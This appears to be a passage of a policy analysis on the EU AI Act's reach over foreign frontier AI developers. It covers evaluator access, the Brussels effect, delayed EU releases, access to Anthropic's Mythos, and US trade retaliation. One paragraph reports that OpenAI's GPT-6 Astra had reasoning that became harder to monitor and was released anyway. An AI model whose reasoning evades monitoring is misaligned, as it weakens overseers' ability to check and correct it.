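The AI Office probably could not station a permanent team at a company in San Francisco under its existing powers. Article 92 lets it demand access to a particular model, but each request must give a purpose, reasons and a deadline. A permanent team would need the company's consent or a change in the law. Even with a new law, the EU has no police powers in California, so its main means of enforcement would still be to keep the company's models out of Europe.

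Consent may be easier to get than it sounds. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Andy Burnham's principles for global rules also allow for independent experts inside laboratories. But a company that invites evaluators can later ask them to leave, perhaps just when they have found something important, so a legal right to stay would strengthen their position.

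Staffing would be a problem too. If the EU placed three people at each of five developers, it would need 15 people, or more than two fifths of a 36-person unit. They would have to be skilled enough to understand what they saw, and the developers could offer them much higher salaries.

Martino Lena thinks access is necessary but would not be enough, because developers still decide much of what counts as safe. When OpenAI tested the capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, it counted a refusal to do a dangerous task as completing the task, a cautious choice because a model that refuses may still have the ability. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway. An EU official present for both decisions would have had no agreed standard by which to object. Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such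 judgements and require them to explain their choices at each one.

A rival would need to know what the safety teams were allowed to do. If they could only watch and report home, even a government with no fear of catastrophe would want its officials inside OpenAI, where they could learn about American technology long before its release. The proposal would be stronger evidence that the EU feared catastrophe if the EU promised to keep commercial secrets from European companies and to delay a model's release in Europe whenever its own inspectors objected.

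## Do foreign developers change their conduct worldwide because of EU rules?

A catastrophe involving AI could begin in any country, so a rule that changes only what Europeans can buy does little to prevent one. It would do much more if developers followed it for all their customers.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford gave this kind of spread its name, the Brussels effect. It is *de facto* when companies apply EU rules outside Europe because that costs less than keeping two versions of a product, and *de jure* when other governments copy the rules. The usual example is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global markets, and it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil, as Crum (2025) notes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*

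The effect on frontier AI developers looks small so far. EU rules have probably changed what some American developers put in their safety documents, but there seems to be no public evidence that the rules have changed how anyone trains a model.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford expects companies to follow EU rules worldwide under five conditions. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to regulate it, and stricter rules than those elsewhere. It must also be hard for companies to escape the rules and expensive for them to make a separate product for Europe. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, applied all five conditions to the AI Act shortly before its adoption. They expected the Act to have a limited effect outside the EU, but considered general-purpose models one of the areas where an effect was more likely.

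The market is certainly large. The EU has 450 million consumers, and Almada and Radu thought that few big providers would give them up.

They also rated the EU's regulatory capacity highly, because it had consulted an expert group, hired AI specialists and regulated product safety for decades. That rating now looks generous for frontier models, because the AI Office's evaluation unit is small and experience regulating toys and machinery is not much help in testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

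CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the EU's rules, finds that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current state law. American laws apply the term "catastrophic" only to events such as those causing more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts disrupted infrastructure and violations of rights. But Illinois has approved a law that requires outside evaluation of frontier models. The AI Act does not require this, so a company that complies with the Act may still have more to do in Illinois.

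A developer cannot avoid the AI Act by moving its headquarters, as a bank can with some financial rules. It can avoid the Act only by staying out of the European market, though it can make that choice separately for each model.

Whether a developer can make a separate product for Europe depends on which stage of development a rule affects. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) uses the term "early forking" for changing a basic feature early in development and then maintaining two versions. If a rule kept dangerous virology papers out of the training data, a developer following it only in Europe would have to train a second model. Security is also hard to split, because a thief who steals the weights from a data centre in Texas has the model that Europeans use too. Test results are also much the same wherever the customers are.

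A developer can easily make different release decisions for different countries. It can block a country's users, write a licence that excludes them or offer a model only to chosen customers. It can also report an incident to the AI Office and nobody else. Developers can easily limit some of the AI Act's duties to the EU but not others, so there is little reason to expect the same Brussels effect from all of them.

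### What the 2022 predictions got right

In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, Siegmann and Anderljung thought a *de facto* effect was particularly likely for large American companies whose products the draft Act classed as high-risk, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. The Commission's own study had estimated the cost of the rules at up to 17% of such systems' development costs, although its later official estimate was 6 to 10%.

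Nobody can test this prediction yet, because the EU has postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027. Siegmann and Anderljung were more tentative about foundation models, for which the draft had no special rules. They suggested that developers might build some EU requirements into the models so that customers' products would comply by default. Foundation models have since become the main test of the Brussels effect.

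They also thought China more likely than the United States to copy EU law. Since then, three American states have approved frontier AI laws that resemble the EU's in important ways. Crum suggests that the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek made China less interested in regulatory cooperation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared developers' safety frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice. It listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

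Siegmann and Anderljung considered a "Washington effect" unlikely because American rules would probably not be stricter than European ones. They were thinking of product rules, but export controls can work faster. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that the American directive of June 2026 took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline worldwide, although it applied only to people who were not American citizens. No EU rule has changed the availability of a frontier model outside Europe so abruptly.

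### The developers' own frameworks came first

The Code of Practice calls for developers of the most capable models to write a framework for assessing and managing severe risks. Anthropic published one in September 2023, almost two years before the Code. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have since published one. The paper describes these frameworks as a foundation for the AI Act and for the laws of California and New York. Anthropic (2026) says more modestly that the principles behind the frameworks helped inform these laws.

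The existence of a framework is therefore poor evidence of a Brussels effect. A change that only the EU had asked for would be better evidence, and the one good candidate is coverage of harmful manipulation. The Code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people. Before the Code, Anthropic's framework did not cover manipulation, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion, a similar risk, from December 2023 until OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

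In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's law "and other regulatory requirements". The announcement listed the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026 Anthropic said the framework also covered harmful manipulation. The Code is the most likely reason for the change, since CSIS lists large-scale manipulation among the risks that the EU covers and American bills do not, but Anthropic does not give a reason. The thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy, which it says reflects its own view of best practice, still do not cover manipulation. Google DeepMind also added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the EU published the Code.

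Anthropic uses one compliance framework for California, New York and the EU, so this looks like a small *de facto* effect. The effect would matter more if the company now tests every model for manipulation and changes those that do badly, but the addition alone does not show that it does.

In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) argues that EU rules will spread if producing one set of evidence for all regulators costs developers less than producing a separate set for each. He wants the AI Office to standardise how developers report their tests, so that an official in Tokyo could use a report written for Brussels. METR, an American group that evaluates frontier models, has already drawn mainly on the Code to write an example framework for a hypothetical developer.

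The Act may also stop developers from doing less than they do now. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that California's law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew. Two months later it revised its voluntary policy and presented many of its safety plans as public goals rather than hard commitments, explaining that one company might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards alone. EU law limits how far a developer selling in Europe can relax its practices. A comparison with what companies did in 2025 could therefore understate the Act's effect, but nobody can observe what they would have done without it.

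### Did American states copy Brussels?

California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce their models' risks. The Code contains much the same measures, but the states didn't necessarily copy it. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, a month before the EU published the final Code, though drafts were already public. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed and that those resembling existing industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed one of the failed bills in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, which went well beyond anything the EU had considered.

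Experimentalist governance, Crum's alternative explanation, fits this history better than the Brussels effect. The political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin use the term for cases where several governments face the same problem, none knows the best solution, and each borrows what seems to work elsewhere. Crum expects AI to develop this way because its risks are less well understood than those of earlier digital technologies. Companies may also welcome some regulation because it helps customers trust their products. The AI Act mostly sets procedures and leaves much of their content open, so it gives other countries less to copy than a detailed standard would.

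Companies could still be spreading EU rules abroad. The Network Law Review describes how businesses that already comply with EU law lobby other governments to adopt similar rules, and Anthropic's support for the California law fits this description. But Anthropic had its own framework before the EU had a Code, and would have gained from a law that made its competitors adopt one too. A state law that accepted compliance with the Code in place of its own requirements would be stronger evidence of EU influence, but no state appears to have one.

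Almada and Radu worry instead that the EU could spread its law without spreading the values behind it. The EU wrote the Act largely as a product-safety law because it has broad powers over its single market but no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. They fear that other countries will copy a framework that is weak on rights and assume it is enough.

Product-safety law suits catastrophic risk better than it suits discrimination, so the objection has less force for frontier models. Part of it still applies, because the public may trust a model for meeting EU rules even though the developer decided for itself what many of those rules required.

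Almada and Radu also describe how the EU pressed the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, to bring its AI treaty into line with the Act. A rival might see this as a sign that the EU wants other countries to use its law whether or not it is the best way to prevent harm. Such influence is one of the gains that would attract an insincere government.

### Models and features that came late or not at all

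Developers have often treated European customers differently from American ones. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and found that the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26%.

The GovAI study found 68 delays and non-releases across the EU and Britain, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video were affected more than those that handle text. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for some languages. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the 68, but the Act's rules for models applied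 for only the last ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

Similar problems affected products built on the models. Fortune (2025) reported in January that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was unavailable in both the EU and Britain. The AI Act does not apply in Britain, so it is unlikely to be the full explanation. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, when it held back its AI features in 2024. Euronews reported in July 2026 that technology companies had also cited the AI Act as a reason for delays. However, these companies have an interest in blaming a law they want the EU to weaken.

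Licences can exclude Europeans even when anyone can download the model. In September 2024 Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models. The Chinese company Tencent has excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from licences for its Hunyuan models.

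These cases weaken the argument that EU rules on training will spread worldwide because it is hard to train separate models for different markets. A developer worried about personal data could have trained one model that satisfied European law and sold it everywhere. Some preferred to train as they liked and keep the model out of Europe, at least for a time.

The harm to Europeans has been modest, and GovAI found that delays became rarer. The EU has waited for the highest-ranked model only once, in 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on its European web app 71 days late, though European software developers could build on it from the first day. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU.

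Foreign officials should be careful about treating the 11% as something the EU gives up for AI safety, because most of it is better evidence of how much Europeans care about privacy.

### European access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find serious security flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. In April 2026, the company gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. TechRepublic reported in *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* that major American banks and the Pentagon had early access but EU institutions did not.

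OpenAI offered the EU access to its new model. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The Commission's spokesman responded that the AI Office would use its powers from August to secure access if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

Senior Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in May to ask in person. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg and CNBC, reported that the US government had blocked some of Anthropic's attempts to share Mythos more widely, and that Anthropic wanted US clearance before giving it to any foreign government.

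At the start of June, Anthropic agreed to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The American export directive followed less than two weeks later. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported. ENISA had received the newer Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners, a delay reported in Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*. The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

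The AI Act may have helped, since access came less than six weeks after the Commission's powers took effect. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers took effect, and the end of the American restrictions could explain the remaining delay. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" with the company. Britain had no comparable law, yet by mid-June AISI had published results showing that an early version of Mythos completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time. A good relationship with the developer and permission from Washington seem to have mattered more than a legal power.

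GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to frontier AI in Europe than regulation is. If so, the threat to close the European market has limited force. The EU can punish a developer for refusing to cooperate, but it cannot make the American government allow a model to leave the country.

### How much the European market can achieve

The EU's bargaining power from its market depends on what it asks developers to do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer earns 100 a year in Europe and is considering three possible rules. For each rule, it can comply worldwide, comply only in Europe, or leave the European market and lose the 100.

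| Rule | Cost of following it in Europe | Added cost of following it elsewhere | Cost of a separate European version | Total cost if worldwide | Total cost if Europe only | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep dangerous virology papers out of the training data | 5 | 8 | 90 | 13 | 95 | Follow it worldwide |
| Wait three months for outside testing before release | 10 | 40 | 1 | 50 | 11 | Follow it in Europe |
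| Train the model without advanced hacking ability | 20 | 150 | 90 | 170 | 110 | Leave Europe |

The developer follows the virology rule worldwide because a second model would cost far more than losing a few customers elsewhere. The testing rule changes only what Europeans get, because delaying a release in one region costs almost nothing. The hacking rule is as hard to apply only in Europe as the virology rule, but many customers want a model that can find security flaws. Leaving Europe would cost 100, which is less than complying with the hacking rule either worldwide or only in Europe.

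A smaller market gives a regulator less power. If the developer earned only 12 in Europe, it would leave rather than follow even the virology rule worldwide. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of Britain's approach to AI regulation, raises the same concern about Britain.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the EU's market is large enough to make developers assess another risk and add it to a document they use worldwide. The market may also be large enough to make them accept moderately expensive changes to training, but the EU has not tested this. The market is probably too small to make the leading companies give up a capability that their other customers will pay for or that the American government wants them to develop.

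Rules of that last kind could do the most to prevent a catastrophe if developers followed them. If developers left, Europeans would lose the models while the danger stayed much the same. Even a sincere European government would then have little reason to pass such a rule, as in the illustrative model's case of retaliation without reach.

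## What does American pressure add to the price of European rules?

In the illustrative model, retaliation could make a safety rule informative even when the regulator behind it has few developers. The United States has put heavy pressure on the EU over its digital rules since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, but nearly all of it concerns online platforms, competition law and taxes. American officials have criticised the AI Act, but none of their tariffs, trade investigations or visa bans seems to target it.

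### What Washington has threatened

In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum against foreign fines and taxes on American technology companies. It named the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers how platforms handle illegal content and advertising (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026).

Trump's preferred threat since then has been Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the American government investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs or other sanctions. *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines* (Fortnam, 2025) reported the threat in September 2025, just after the Commission fined Google $3.5 billion in a competition case.

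The next threat was broader. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act over its blue checkmarks. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) then warned that it could respond with fees or restrictions on European services, which Section 301 also allows, according to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*. The USTR named companies that had enjoyed open access to the American market, including Mistral, DHL and SAP, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer, could therefore have lost some of its American customers because of the fine on X, although the US does not appear to have imposed any such fees.

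In June 2026, a day after the EU ratified its trade deal with the United States, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country that taxed the digital services of American companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). In July the Commission fined Google another €890 million, this time under the Digital Markets Act. The next day Trump announced a formal investigation, predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said that the fines would "be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). As of early December, USTR does not seem to have published a notice opening that investigation.

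Washington has treated the AI Act more gently. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU objected to the draft Code of Practice. In November 2026 the United States tried to turn Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU governments worried about vague definitions, the text's language on superintelligence and the risk to their freedom to regulate. Such a pact could limit future AI rules without tariffs, because governments would have to accept its terms to get its benefits.

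### What the EU has paid so far

The clearest penalty targeted individuals. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. Four worked for groups that campaign against online hatred and disinformation. The fifth was Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner until 2024.

The stated complaint against Breton was about the Digital Services Act, but he had also been responsible for the AI Act. Officials who now enforce the AI Act might reasonably wonder whether they could be banned too. A visa ban would also hinder their work, because an official who cannot enter the United States cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco.

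Steel is the best example of an economic cost. In October 2026 the US administration renewed a warning that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026). The United States had imposed the steel tariffs for other reasons, but if its offer to lower them is genuine, European steelmakers are still paying them partly because the EU has refused it.

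Other American tariffs are harder to connect to digital rules. In July 2026, after the Supreme Court struck down Trump's largest tariffs, the administration announced new ones on more than 60 countries, accusing them of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. On 25 November, USTR (2026) found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies was unfairly burdening American commerce. It proposed tariffs of 15% on EU goods and up to 20% on Chinese goods, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026).

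The EU would probably face a tariff similar to the current 15% even if it had never fined Google or passed the AI Act, although a suspicious European could see the 15% as the tariff that Trump promised in July under a different name. The EU accepted the same rate for most of its exports in the 2025 trade deal, before the Supreme Court's decision, and 13 other economies are in the same position.

The EU has therefore faced some consequences for its platform rules, involving visas and steel. For the AI Act, it has mostly accepted a risk of later retaliation. That risk still matters because a government that expects retaliation may be deterred before any occurs.

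### How the EU has responded

The EU has kept enforcing its digital laws. It fined Apple and Meta in April 2025, two months after Trump's memorandum, and fined Google in July 2026 despite the earlier threats. The AI Office began enforcing the frontier rules in August, soon after Trump announced the investigation.

The US government has also been willing to talk. In April 2026 the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told a congressional committee that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital regulation from the EU, South Korea and Australia (The Korea Times, 2026). He also said that month that the US and the EU were discussing the Digital Markets Act "really for the first time ever". *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, quotes that remark and proposes an investigation targeting the Act if the talks fail.

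The Commission's language on AI has become bolder. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, argued at a summit in early September that the United States was reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws. On 16 September, Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wanted to control the speed of frontier development. A few weeks later, Virkkunen pledged to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. Uuk reports that the EU has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety.

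These statements are easy to make. A rival may learn more from a *New York Times* report from late September, which Uuk summarises. According to the report, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to strengthen regulation, because of the economic and geopolitical damage it might do if other countries did not follow. They apparently took the threat of retaliation seriously. If they open a major AI case anyway, a rival can give them some credit for acting despite that risk. Their hesitation also suggests a limit to the damage they would accept.

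By late November several European leaders seemed ready to fight Trump over a digital tax, defence procurement and financing for Ukraine, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which summarises Politico. AI was not among the issues. Macron pointed out that France had supported a digital levy since 2018. A government that risks a trade war over a tax shows resolve, but it may only want the revenue.

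### The airline emissions dispute of 2012

The EU has faced serious retaliation before over a rule that applied to foreign companies. Its emissions trading system requires companies to hand in an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A 2008 law extended the system to airlines from 1 January 2012. It covered emissions from the whole journey of every flight that took off from or landed at an EU airport, whatever the airline's nationality. An American airline flying from San Francisco to Frankfurt therefore needed allowances for emissions over Nevada and the Atlantic.

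The EU planned to give airlines 85% of the emissions allowances free in the first year and auction the rest. An airline would owe €100 for each tonne of emissions its allowances did not cover, and the EU could ban persistent offenders from its airports. Like the AI Act, the law relied on foreign companies wanting access to Europe, since a foreign airline could avoid it only by flying elsewhere. American airlines sued, but in December 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law was compatible with international law.

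The direct cost was small. The Commission expected airlines to pay no more than about €12 per passenger, even on long flights. Other governments objected mainly to the principle that the EU could charge for emissions outside its own airspace.

China responded first, when its aviation regulator forbade Chinese airlines in February 2012 to join the system without government permission. The following month, Airbus's parent company said China was refusing to approve Airbus orders worth at least $12 billion. Airbus and several European airlines then asked the leaders of France, Germany, Britain and Spain to intervene. By then, more than 20 countries, including the United States, China, India and Russia, had met in Moscow and drawn up a list of possible countermeasures.

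The American response was slower and more legalistic. In November 2012 President Obama signed a bill allowing the transportation secretary to bar American airlines from taking part. Until then the airlines had complied under protest. In May the Commission said that only ten airlines, eight Chinese and two Indian, had failed to report their emissions.

The EU nevertheless gave way before it had collected any allowances for long-haul flights. On 12 November 2012 the climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, announced a one-year suspension of the law for flights between Europe and the rest of the world. Airlines did not have to hand in their first allowances until the following April. She said the suspension would give the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, a chance to agree on a global system, and warned that the full law would return automatically if ICAO failed.

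In October 2013 ICAO promised only to develop a system by 2016. The Commission proposed charging for the part of each journey inside European airspace. France, Germany and Britain, which all build parts of Airbus planes, opposed this, and the EU extended the exemption. The system ICAO adopted in 2016 is much weaker. It makes airlines offset only the growth in their emissions above a baseline, and joining is voluntary for countries until 2027.

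The EU had a favourable court ruling and almost complete compliance, but it still backed down when retaliation threatened Airbus, an important exporter. It also failed to carry out its threat to restore the law. The fairly clear lesson for other governments was that they could weaken the EU's resolve to enforce a rule by threatening a major European exporter.

The dispute was much weaker evidence that the EU did not care about the climate. The EU kept charging for flights within Europe, where European airlines paid most of the cost, and dropped the charge for flights that had drawn foreign governments into the dispute. An observer could conclude that the EU was sincere but would not give up much to impose its policy on others. Supporters of the suspension could add that the EU had wanted a global system all along, although the weak system it got makes this less convincing.

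A similar retreat over AI would leave much less of the law in place. Flights within Europe accounted for about a quarter of the emissions that the original airline law covered, whereas frontier AI rules that exempted foreign developers would cover little more than Mistral. The politics might also be easier for the EU this time, because Washington and Beijing opposed the airline law together, while most of the open pressure over digital rules is American. But the EU could retreat the same way it did before, by suspending enforcement while countries negotiate the global AI agreement that Virkkunen wants. If the negotiations produce nothing, a rival should look at whether enforcement resumes.

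The carbon dispute continues. USTR is examining whether the EU's carbon tax on imports harms American producers, according to Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*.

### Why the price of the AI rules is hard to isolate

In 2012 outsiders could see roughly what the airline law would cost Europe, because China was withholding specific orders over it. But a future American tariff might have many causes at once, including fines on Google, a French tax, overcapacity and an AI case.

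Section 301 weakens the connection further, because the United States usually retaliates against a different industry. In *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), an article for Yicai, the trade consultant Yan Guangpu warns that a dispute over technology platforms could hurt European exporters that have nothing to do with technology. Winemakers or carmakers who lost sales probably wouldn't know how much of their loss to blame on the AI Act.

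The signal depends on how much retaliation the AI rules add, not on the total. Suppose the EU is considering a case against an American AI developer. Using the invented numbers from the earlier model, the EU loses 0.4 directly by enforcing a rule that governs 90% of the frontier. Either kind of government gains 2 from the case, and a sincere one gains another 5.4 in safety. The EU would lose 6 from American tariffs, which have a 50% chance of following if it opens the case. The table compares three possible chances of tariffs if it doesn't open the case.

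| Chance of tariffs without the AI case | Chance with it | Expected cost that the case adds | Total cost of the case | Insincere net gain | Sincere net gain | Who opens the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 3.0 | 3.4 | −1.4 | 4.0 | Sincere only |
| 40% | 50% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.4 | Both |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 7.0 | Both |

An official in Beijing would see the same dispute each time, with a 50% chance of tariffs. But the case is informative only when it causes most of that risk, because it would have to raise the chance of tariffs by about 27 percentage points to deter an insincere government.

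With Trump already promising tariffs over the Google fines, the EU's position in 2026 looks closer to the lower two rows. An AI case could still bring more American pressure than a competition case. OpenAI and Anthropic matter to American hopes of staying ahead of China in a way that Google's app store does not, so a Commission order to withdraw one of their leading models might provoke a stronger response than another fine would. Nobody outside the White House, and perhaps nobody inside it, can reliably estimate how much stronger.

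European voters may also enjoy seeing their leaders defy Trump, which would add to an insincere government's gain from an AI case. In the top row, the case would deter an insincere government only if its gain stayed below 3.4.

A rival can learn more from how the EU enforces the AI Act under Trump than from the decision to pass it. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, while Biden was still in office, so its negotiators had little reason to expect punitive tariffs. Zhao Yongsheng, an economist quoted in the same Yicai article, describes a tacit understanding under Presidents Obama and Biden, in which Washington put up with European fines to keep relations stable.

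### What would show that the EU is paying for safety

Washington has already offered lower steel tariffs in return for softer enforcement of the Digital Markets Act. If it made the same offer for the AI Act's frontier rules and the EU refused, European steelmakers would be paying for those rules in particular, which would be evidence that the EU fears catastrophe. The best evidence would be the EU giving up a digital tax or easing its platform rules to protect the frontier rules. If it sacrificed the frontier rules to save a tax, a rival would have good reason to doubt that fear.

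Retaliation within AI would also be easier to interpret than a general tariff. A future export directive could be a punishment for European regulation, though the one of June 2026 was not. If Washington blocked a new model because of an AI Act investigation and the EU continued the investigation anyway, observers could see what the EU was giving up and why.

Fines are harder to interpret because they go into the EU budget and reduce what member states have to pay. Greer has complained that the EU's fines on Google add up to more than 2% of that budget, which is more than many member states contribute. If the Commission ordered OpenAI to secure its test environments but waived the fine, member states would save nothing. But Washington might also be less angry, so the EU would be risking less. The order would be the strongest evidence of the EU's motives if Washington had threatened to retaliate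 against it even without a fine.

A signal depends on the cost that a government expects, so records of what European officials expected would also help. A leaked Commission estimate of the trade damage from an AI case, written before the commissioners approved the case, would be more useful than a calculation made years later. A rival would have to allow for the possibility that the leak was deliberate.

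The EU's choice may become visible very soon. USTR is accepting comments on its proposed tariffs until 5 January, and the Commission's expected investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic could begin before then. If the commissioners open the investigations before Washington has settled the European rate, they will give Trump a new grievance at a bad time for European exporters. A delay of a few weeks would be harder to interpret, because the AI Office may just need longer to read the companies' replies.

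## What does regulating foreign developers tell Washington and Beijing?

Suppose the European Commission opens its expected cases against OpenAI and Anthropic and orders both companies to test their AI agents more safely. Officials in Washington and Beijing would learn more from the order about whether the EU stands firm under pressure than about whether it fears a catastrophe. They could also learn something about how careful the two companies are, but almost nothing about what the American government means to do with powerful AI.

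| Subject of the inference | Washington as observer | Beijing as observer |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's belief in catastrophic risk | Weak evidence, because protectionism could also explain the order | Weak evidence, because a quarrel over trade or technology could also explain it |
| The EU's resolve | Fairly good evidence if the EU expected retaliation | Fairly good evidence, with a hint of how the EU would treat Chinese developers |
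| The companies' conduct | Little that Washington could not find out itself | Possibly useful, if the EU publishes what it finds |
| The American government's intentions | Nothing new | Almost nothing |

If the EU investigated a Chinese developer instead, Washington would be the one to learn something about the company.

### Who needs reassurance about Europe?

According to Yoder, reassurance makes sense only under three conditions. The observer must be unsure of the other government's goals. Those goals must not conflict too sharply with the observer's own, because a very hostile government would rather pursue its aims at once than spend time building trust. The observer must also be able to protect itself in ways that hurt the other government, which would otherwise have no reason to care whether the observer trusted it.

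If China slowed its own developers, it could meet all three conditions. Washington does not know what Beijing would do with a lead in AI, and the two governments' aims may be compatible enough for a deal. Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to protect itself, so Beijing could hope that more trust would lead to looser controls.

The EU does not meet the last condition. Europe is unlikely to lead in AI soon, so neither Washington nor Beijing is taking burdensome precautions against European AI that they might drop if the EU were careful. The EU's frontier rules therefore do little to reassure anyone about Europe itself.

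Washington does have reason to fear that the EU will use a safety law to handicap American companies. It can respond with tariffs that hurt European exporters, so all three conditions hold here and the EU has good reason to reassure it. Investigating more American companies would increase that fear. The EU could reassure Washington better by treating Mistral as strictly as American companies and explaining each decision in enough detail for American lawyers to check it.

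A treaty limiting frontier development would change the situation. A developer might then try to train a forbidden model in a country that didn't enforce the limits, and Washington and Beijing would want to know whether Europe would allow that.

### Resolve is easier to show

Showing resolve is easier for an honest government, because it loses nothing by making a threat it means to carry out. Yoder adds that even the money a resolved government spends often brings it some benefit, as spending on troops does if fighting starts. Similarly, hiring another hundred evaluators at the AI Office would be a good investment for the EU if it planned to bring cases, but mostly a waste if it didn't.

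A government that intends to act loses little by making a firm threat, so observers have reason to be suspicious of vague ones. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission stood "ready to take all necessary steps", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen named no step and no date, so the Commission could send another letter and close the matter without breaking its word. A promise to open cases unless the companies changed their tests by January would have been harder to abandon.

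The vagueness may simply be legal caution. The Commission has to consider the companies' replies before it reaches a conclusion, and if a commissioner announced the outcome in advance, the companies' lawyers could use that to argue for overturning it. An observer should therefore judge the EU's resolve mainly by what the Commission does after considering the replies.

If the cases go ahead while Washington is threatening tariffs, American officials will learn that threats work less well on the EU than they hoped. Officials in Beijing might conclude that an EU willing to confront its main ally would also enforce the rules against DeepSeek or Alibaba. That is plausible but far from certain, because a dispute with China would threaten different European exporters, and the EU gave way over airline emissions when China withheld orders from Airbus.

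### Several possible motives

An observer who is sure of the EU's resolve may still not know which goal the EU is pursuing. Yoder compares this problem to an equation with more than one unknown and illustrates it with China's push for control of the South China Sea, which could be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States cares much more about military power and shipping than about the islands themselves. American officials can see that China is being assertive, but they cannot tell how much this threatens American interests.

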